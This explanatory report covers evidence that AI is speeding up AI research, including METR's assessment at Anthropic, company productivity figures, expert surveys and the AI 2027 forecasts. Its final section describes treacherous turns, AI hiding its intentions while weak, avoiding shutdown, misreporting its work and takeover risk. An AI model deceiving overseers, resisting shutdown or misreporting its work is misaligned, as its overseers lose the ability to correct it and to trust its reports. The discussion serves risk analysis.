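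Even where AI can do a task, someone has to explain it, check the result and deal with the failures. Suppose a task takes a person four hours and an AI succeeds at it half the time, which puts the task at the AI's time horizon. The person spends an hour writing instructions and checking the answer, and does the whole task alone if the answer is wrong. The average is then 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 hours, a third faster than working without AI. If instructions and checking take two hours, the gain disappears, and if they take three, using the AI is slower than working alone.

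Better models improve these figures, but by less than you would expect from their scores. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the average falls to 1.8 hours, which makes the person 2.2 times as fast. If it never fails, the average falls to one hour, which makes the person four times as fast, and they can't go any faster while still spending that hour. The hour may also grow as tasks get longer. METR expects an AI that needs help half as often to fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes more human work to fix. A company could speed up further by not checking the answers, but it would then build its next system on undetected mistakes.

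## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

A controlled test can show that AI does a research task well, but not that it helps a company reach its next model sooner. Measuring that requires comparing the company's progress before and after its staff began handing work to AI, and few outsiders have seen the necessary records. The main exception is METR, which published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also published their own figures.

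### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's recorded scores for them.

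Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so a model's score can be estimated from whichever tests it has taken. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

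| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The main estimate is roughly two years of progress at the old rate within one year. Its interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only errors in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest benchmarks are much harder than the older ones, a model that solves them has improved a lot and recent progress looks fast, but if they are only a little harder, the same results look ordinary. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone cannot rule out an acceleration of only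 10%.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. Its benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the maximum, so fewer tests can measure further progress.

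### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI adds about 0.7 to the old pace of 1, and everything else adds about 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models roughly 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raises that pace by about 60%.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them.

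Most of the acceleration inside AI companies comes from AI helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

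1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
2. Better algorithms require researchers' work and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, which is 4 to 9 times.
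3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary speed-up may be about 10 times.

Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Also, people who finish their own tasks 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run.

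The second step also assumes that researchers can partly make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu could not establish this from company records. If compute is harder to replace, researchers would have to be even faster to produce the same acceleration. So if Anthropic's researchers do not work ten times as fast, the true acceleration may be below two, or more of it may come from other causes.

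### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

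Outside readers can examine how METR fitted the benchmark trend, but they cannot check its reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI or its assessment of what might stop the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

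Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capability work, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all this, and added that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

### Anthropic's code counts and staff survey

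Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of speed, because engineers still have to decide what the code should do and check the result. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so the fixes did not save the company four years of work.

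Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold figure still implies coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

People cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change. When the company ran this review on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind failures of its website.

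In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's earlier trial had shown that programmers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. METR (2026) reviewed evidence from an earlier survey at the company and criticised its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party question the staff instead.

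Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its engineers' most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. The mix of tasks changed over time, which can change the success rate even if the model stays the same.

### OpenAI's records of agent use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much its research staff use AI agents. By mid-August, the agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time in total than the humans worked. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

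These figures measure how much AI the company uses, and more use does not always mean more progress. An agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI also found that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025. But the company had much more compute by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

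Researchers still guide much of the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. But staff asked for help less often in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments.

OpenAI also had an AI agent judge whether its coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. It measured a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. As agents take over the easier work, the tasks they still fail at will take up more of the researchers' time.

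Changes in the success rate are hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. They may assign harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement, or learn which tasks agents do well and assign more of those, which would exaggerate it.

### Commercial reasons to report or deny acceleration

AI companies have a commercial interest in reporting that their research is speeding up, because investors pay for expected growth. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures on code and productivity were unaudited and came out days after the company had filed to go public.

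A company may also have reasons to report less acceleration. A doubling of the pace matters under Anthropic's safety policy, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have passed that figure. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

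These incentives could bias a company's figures in either direction, so readers cannot assume that the figures are too high. Independent access helps with both problems, but only to the extent that the company lets the results be published.

### Public discoveries in three fields

If AI speeds up research, discoveries should also become more frequent outside the AI companies. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for a change around January 2026 in public records of software flaws, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

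Reports of software flaws rose sharply:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in part of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) |

In the records for curl and OpenSSL, most of the increase is credited to AI, but AI is mentioned in only 1.3% of Microsoft's entries for 2026. The number of serious flaws grew more slowly than the total. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of disclosed flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been used by attackers rose by 10%. Attackers may use a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the second figure may still catch up. Some of the rise may also reflect how much companies spent looking for flaws.

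METR saw a probable acceleration in mathematics but could not measure it well. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, though a count of papers does not measure their value. METR also checked several well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. It called this weak evidence of acceleration.

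Algorithmic progress matters most for a software-driven explosion, and METR found no clear acceleration in it by August. METR followed seven long-running efforts, including a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had made five contributions to that competition, but they accounted for little of the total improvement. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, as it had since 2013.

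METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported that AI could improve many algorithms cheaply. AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, or AI may be less suited to this kind of problem. A large improvement in one part of a system can also have little effect on the whole. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its system AlphaEvolve had sped up one important calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 23%. This reduced total training time by 1%, which implies that the calculation had taken up about a twentieth of that time.

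The public record therefore neither confirms nor contradicts METR's finding at Anthropic. A company could improve its training methods much faster than before without any sign of it in public competitions.

### A one-off speed-up or a loop that feeds itself

A new tool can speed up research once without starting a feedback loop. Suppose AI makes every researcher four times as productive, and later models help no more than the first. Research speeds up, but it also uses up the easier ideas faster. In the standard research equation, progress then gradually slows to its old rate. The company remains ahead of where it would have been, but the lead stops growing.

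In a self-feeding loop, each new model helps researchers more than the last one did, so the pace can keep rising.

The table shows three simple ways a company could make two years' worth of progress in the first year. One year of data is too little to tell them apart. The figures are total progress, in years at the old pace.

| Time since the change | One jump, then the old pace | Pace doubles once and stays there | Pace doubles every year |
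|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 years | 4 | 6 | 14 |

Anthropic's unreleased models provide some evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support the argument that Mythos Preview was a jump and that progress then continued at its old rate. METR also included internal models, dated by when most employees could use them. These newer models stayed well above the old trend, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic estimate, to 1.9. This favours a lasting change of pace, but it doesn't show that the pace is still rising.

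A lasting change can also have a cause other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The likely cause was a new way of training models. METR's comparison period for Anthropic begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after that change, and the recent acceleration is in addition to the earlier one.

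Even if progress holds steady at twice its old rate, that could be a sign that AI is contributing more and more. Cotra argues that human staff numbers are still rising at about their old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it stopped growing, progress should slow again.

It would be most useful to measure how the pace of progress changes over several generations of models while staff and compute grow no faster than before. A pace that rose with each generation would suggest a feedback loop, while a return towards the old rate would suggest a one-off gain. To confirm that AI was the cause, a company could randomly assign some teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much each group improved its training methods. Repeating this with every new model would show whether AI's help was growing quickly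 enough to sustain the acceleration. Anthropic already has estimates of its algorithmic progress that would help answer the same question, but it redacted them from METR's assessment.

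## Surveys, forecasts and scenarios

The measurements from inside AI companies cover little more than a year, and nobody knows whether the acceleration they suggest will continue. The expectations of informed people are a separate kind of evidence. Researchers have collected them through interviews and probability estimates, and one group of forecasters wrote a detailed scenario supported by a mathematical model.

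### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 main questions, including how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would release such systems and how worried the researcher was.

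Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 of the interviews also contained technical doubts about explosive growth, so many who took the danger seriously were unsure it would happen.

Participants disagreed mainly about whether a clear path leads from current systems to automated research. Most of the company researchers thought it did and expected to get there by steady improvement. University researchers more often expected fundamental obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce the ideas that change a field, partly because people often can't recognise such an idea until it has worked. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them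 out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

The split between company researchers and academics is weak evidence about who is right, because both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. Company researchers see unreleased systems and have watched earlier objections fail, but their employers need to impress investors, and people who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for these companies. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards criticism and that discussing an intelligence explosion could get them "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

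The study's summary also reports a stronger result on secrecy than the detailed count supports. According to the summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves. In the detailed count, 20 participants gave a clear answer about what AI companies would do. Ten expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected them to release the systems publicly, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

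The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. The interviewers asked about the scenario *AI 2027*, and described it to anyone who hadn't read it, shortly before asking whether the person expected an intelligence explosion. That order may have made an explosion easier to imagine.

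One company researcher planned on METR's time horizon doubling every four months and guessed that reaching 40 hours would take five more doublings. On that schedule, the horizon would have been about five hours in April 2026. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced that month.

### METR's pilot study

Interviews show how people reason, but one person's "plausible" is hard to compare with another's. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked for probabilities. Their panel had eight specialists in AI or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests.

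The panel estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. The acceleration would count as threefold if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. A year's worth of progress would then take four months.

| Condition | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
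| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Almost all of the convergence came from the superforecasters. The specialists' median hardly moved, perhaps because they already expected AI to reach that level or thought research skill alone would not be enough. Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in *RE-Bench*, which many of them expected by 2027.

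The specialists and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The specialists' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap. Most specialists took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level in all areas. Superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

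There were so few participants that replacing one or two could have changed the medians substantially. On several questions, the answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more.

METR later found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't settle the pilot's question. The finding covers only one company, and its baseline is 2024 and 2025, when AI was already progressing faster than in the years the pilot used. Twice that faster pace could be close to the threefold speedup in the pilot's question, but it would have to last two years and hold for the field as a whole.

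### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, after about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down.

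A separate model supplies the dates for the takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide the rise into four stages:

- **Superhuman coder.** AI does the programming work of the company's best engineers, 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 copies for each human researcher on 5% of its compute.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** AI does the same for all AI research, including the choice of experiments.
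- **Superintelligent AI researcher.** AI is far better at AI research than the best person.
- **Artificial superintelligence.** AI is far better than the best person at every intellectual task.

For each stage, they estimated how long people working without AI would take to reach the next one on the same computers, and how much AI at that stage would speed up software progress.

| Stage | Median date | 80% interval | Years for people alone to reach the next stage | Speed-up from AI |
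|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | – | 4 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 19 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 95 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | – | 2,000 times |

The third stage shows how the model turns decades into months. Nineteen years of human work would take nine months at 25 times the speed and four weeks at 250 times. If the speed-up rises exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work progresses, the stage takes a little under four months.

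The speed-ups in research are much smaller than the gains in labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes programming about 100 times as fast, but research only 5 times as fast, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to run. Their figures are still high compared with other estimates. For a workforce of the same size and speed, Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate was an eightfold speed-up, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 25-fold. Part of the difference is that the systems in *AI 2027* match the best researcher, while Davidson and Houlden's match the researchers they replace.

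The forecast is most uncertain about how long each step would take humans working without AI. For the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, the 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

The AI 2027 scenario also moves faster than its writers' median forecasts, although they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-writer Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. The details are even less likely. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems acquire in the story.

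### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published an unusually full record of how their forecasts have changed. The table gives their median dates for artificial general intelligence, which they now define as AI at least as good as top experts at almost every intellectual task. The older entries used looser definitions. The dates come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario.

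| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025, partly because of a new model. The model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, mainly because METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

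The group also compares the scenario with actual events. In April 2026 it judged that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. At the time, AI's measured help to researchers was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the level in the scenario. Some of the scenario's political developments had not happened by August, when AI Futures Project saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort.

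METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic reversed the earlier assessment of research speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from the report that AI is making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their individual estimates of the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

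The new date for a superhuman AI researcher comes from several methods. Extending the recent trend in research skill in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's figure, gives February 2027. These results are less independent than they look, because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had become somewhat more confident in a date because three methods agreed on it, but he abandoned that date by November.

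### Clark, Christiano and Mowshowitz

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he says he expects a person to be able to ask a system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do the work. He cites the direction of the technology, whose pace he expects to increase, and early signs that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Axios calls the announcement "also a positioning play", since Anthropic sells itself as the responsible AI company.

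A company's interest in a forecast is a reason to look for an outside check, though it does not make the forecast false. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects events to have clearly falsified that prediction by the middle of the year.

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals would make the decisions that matter on Earth, and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano considers the chance of this happening within the three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

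A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within one year nearer to 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year if development doesn't slow. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month, and to METR's findings at Anthropic.

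Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He also called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, a request that a commercial motive would hardly explain.

He has long expected a "slow" takeoff, meaning that weaker AI would transform the economy first, but he always thought the last stage could be very quick. The takeoff he now considers possible is closer to the fast one, to which he earlier gave about a one-in-three chance. World output has not come near to doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrived by late 2027, the takeoff could count as slow under his economic test only if the economy took years to respond.

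Others who follow the same evidence are more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also thinks many of them should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing the acceleration.

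### Shared evidence and untested forecasters

Agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. The AI Futures Project and Christiano cited METR's report within a week of each other, and Anthropic had redacted much of the report's evidence. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, both forecasts are wrong. The forecasters also persuade one another. Kokotajlo attributes his change from 2027 to 2028 mainly to an argument that Lifland helped develop.

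Forecasters' past accuracy is only a partial guide to how well they can predict an intelligence explosion. In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the RAND research institute. Both have shown skill at predicting familiar kinds of events, but neither they nor METR's superforecasters have a record of predicting an intelligence explosion, because one has never happened.

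Forecasts of developments before a hard takeoff can be checked sooner, and recent ones have been both too high and too low. The AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI would help researchers by early 2026, then underestimated how much it would help by autumn. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even a good record on such forecasts may be little evidence about a hard takeoff. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also predicted higher scores on a difficult mathematics test. But someone can expect high scores and still doubt that they bring human-level AI any closer, so correctly predicting the scores would not show that person to be right or wrong about a takeoff.

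## Why a rapid jump makes deployment dangerous

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other inventions forward by years or decades. They also expect it to make advanced AI more dangerous, because threats could arrive faster than people can prepare for them, people could lose control of AI systems, and one company or state could gain power that nobody else can check.

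Deployment includes internal deployment, where a company uses a system for its own research, often before anyone outside knows the system exists. In an improvement loop, internal use comes first, so by the time a company reviews a system for public release, that system may already have helped build its successor.

### Learning from weaker systems

Engineers usually make a technology safe by finding out why it failed and building the next version differently. This works if people can survive the failures and have time to learn from them. Ord points out that bigger jumps between AI releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

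Yudkowsky calls the extreme case the "first critical try". Above some level of capability, a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could kill everyone. Developers can correct their mistakes with weaker systems, but the first system above that level has to work the first time, because nobody would be left to correct it if it failed. He thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

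Tests on a weaker system give limited reassurance about a stronger one. If a system passes 1,000 independent safety tests without a failure, its failure rate in similar situations is very probably below 0.3%. But a much stronger successor will have options that the first system never had. For example, a system that cannot break into a bank's computers will never do so in a test, so its record can't be used to predict how a system with that skill would behave.

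Developers could reduce this problem by advancing in small steps and testing at each one. Astral Codex Ten gives this as the main benefit of a slow takeoff, since people could study AI slightly below human level and involve governments before the situation became desperate. In a fast takeoff, researchers would have to work out all the necessary theory in advance, without trial and error. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he expects that, however small the steps, some problems will appear only when a system is able to defeat its makers.

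### Good behaviour while weak

Bostrom describes one such problem in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book. He imagines a future in which driverless vehicles and military robots sometimes kill people by mistake. As engineers make the machines more intelligent, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. A research team then tests a more general AI in an isolated computer environment, where its behaviour also improves as it becomes more intelligent. The team releases it, with disastrous results.

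He calls this a treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own aims once it is too strong for anyone to stop. The AI need not have planned this from the start. In one of his examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, so it becomes more helpful as its abilities grow. Eventually it works out that it could achieve the goal more fully by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal never changed, so nobody who tested its earlier behaviour would have found anything wrong.

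A faster rise also leaves less time for a deceptive AI to give itself away. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, it has to hide its intentions for a year. At ten times that speed, it would have to hide them for about five weeks.

One reply is that AI systems will probably deceive people clumsily before they can do it well, which would give developers a warning. This fits Christiano's view that powerful systems have weaker predecessors, and today's systems sometimes misreport what they have done. But in a rapid rise, skilful attempts would soon follow the clumsy ones. Yudkowsky adds that training a system to stop showing bad intentions may partly teach it to hide them better.

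### Abilities that spread further than good behaviour

Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) describes a failure that can begin without deception. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. It teaches them to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft. The systems also learn to answer moral questions correctly, and the company concludes that making AI safe was easy.

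In a rapid jump, one system becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn", and he expects the system's good behaviour to break down at the same moment. He argues that a system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, so those lessons keep working in new situations. He sees nothing that would pull its aims towards what people want in the same way. A system with almost any aim would also have a reason to avoid being shut down, which works against its earlier training.

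His main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it gave them a taste for food and sex. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't make it their overriding aim, but kept the same tastes and invented condoms. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* objects, as Pope does, that humanity's leap happened for reasons specific to evolution.

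Some researchers disagree with Soares and believe that good behaviour will carry over to new situations better than ability will. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much AI will learn by itself and how much people will supervise it. The review is mostly pessimistic, and notes that people's own discoveries gave them choices their instincts had not evolved to handle, such as video games and contraception. In a hard takeoff, AI systems would make most of the discoveries, with less supervision than today, so they would be closer to the case that worries Soares.

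Soares's prediction is hard to check in advance. He thinks language models' good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, and he admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. This is a real weakness in a theory, but a company deciding whether to use a much stronger system still cannot rule the failure out by testing weaker ones. Soares adds that a sharp left turn could happen without recursive self-improvement, so a slower route to powerful AI would not necessarily avoid it.

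### Evaluations that finish too late

Suppose a company takes three months to evaluate a new AI system. If progress is ten times as fast as it is today, the field will advance as much during the evaluation as it would in 30 months at today's pace.

Anthropic reports that in March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours, 180 times as long. At ten times the pace, the same progress would take about ten weeks. A company could then have a system like Opus 4.6 before it had finished evaluating one like Opus 3.

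To limit the change to three months' worth of progress, the company would have to complete the evaluation in nine days. It could use AI to run many tests faster, but people would still need time to understand the results and agree on what to do, and some faults appear only after long use. The company could also wait for each evaluation to finish before building anything stronger, although a rival that did not wait would gain 30 months' worth of progress each time.

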